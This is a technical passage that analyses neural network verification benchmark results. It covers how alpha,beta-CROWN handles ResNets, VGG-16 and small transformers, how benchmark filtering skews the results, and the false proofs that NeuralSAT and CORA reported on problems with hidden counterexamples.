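Small dependence sets can't explain the proofs for the ResNets. A central neuron after 17 convolutions of 3×3 depends on the whole of a 32×32 image even without strides, and two dense layers follow. Training is a more likely explanation, as it is for the easy ResNet and the hard 500-ReLU network in Liao and colleagues' tests. The designers trained the CIFAR-100 networks using CROWN bounds. They also left out the problems that plain CROWN could prove, so α,β-CROWN would have settled a larger share of an unfiltered set.

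VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, with 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems. The problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture. With one free pixel, at most 9 of the 50,176 positions in the first layer can change, so a verifier can treat nearly all the early neurons as constants. Kaulen and colleagues don't say how many of the problems had only one free pixel or how large the changes were, so this result is weak evidence that exact verifiers can handle VGG-16 in general.

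α,β-CROWN proved a larger share of the transformer problems than of the CIFAR-100 ResNet problems, even though the transformers have no small windows after their first attention layer. The transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. Counting only settled problems makes the dense networks look easier to verify than they are, because most of those problems had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 49 dense-network problems with no known counterexample.

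Proofs also depend on correct software. One benchmark contained 50 problems on a network with convolutional and dense layers. Each problem had a counterexample that the benchmark's designers had hidden from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported proofs for 12 others, and CORA found none and wrongly reported proofs for 18.
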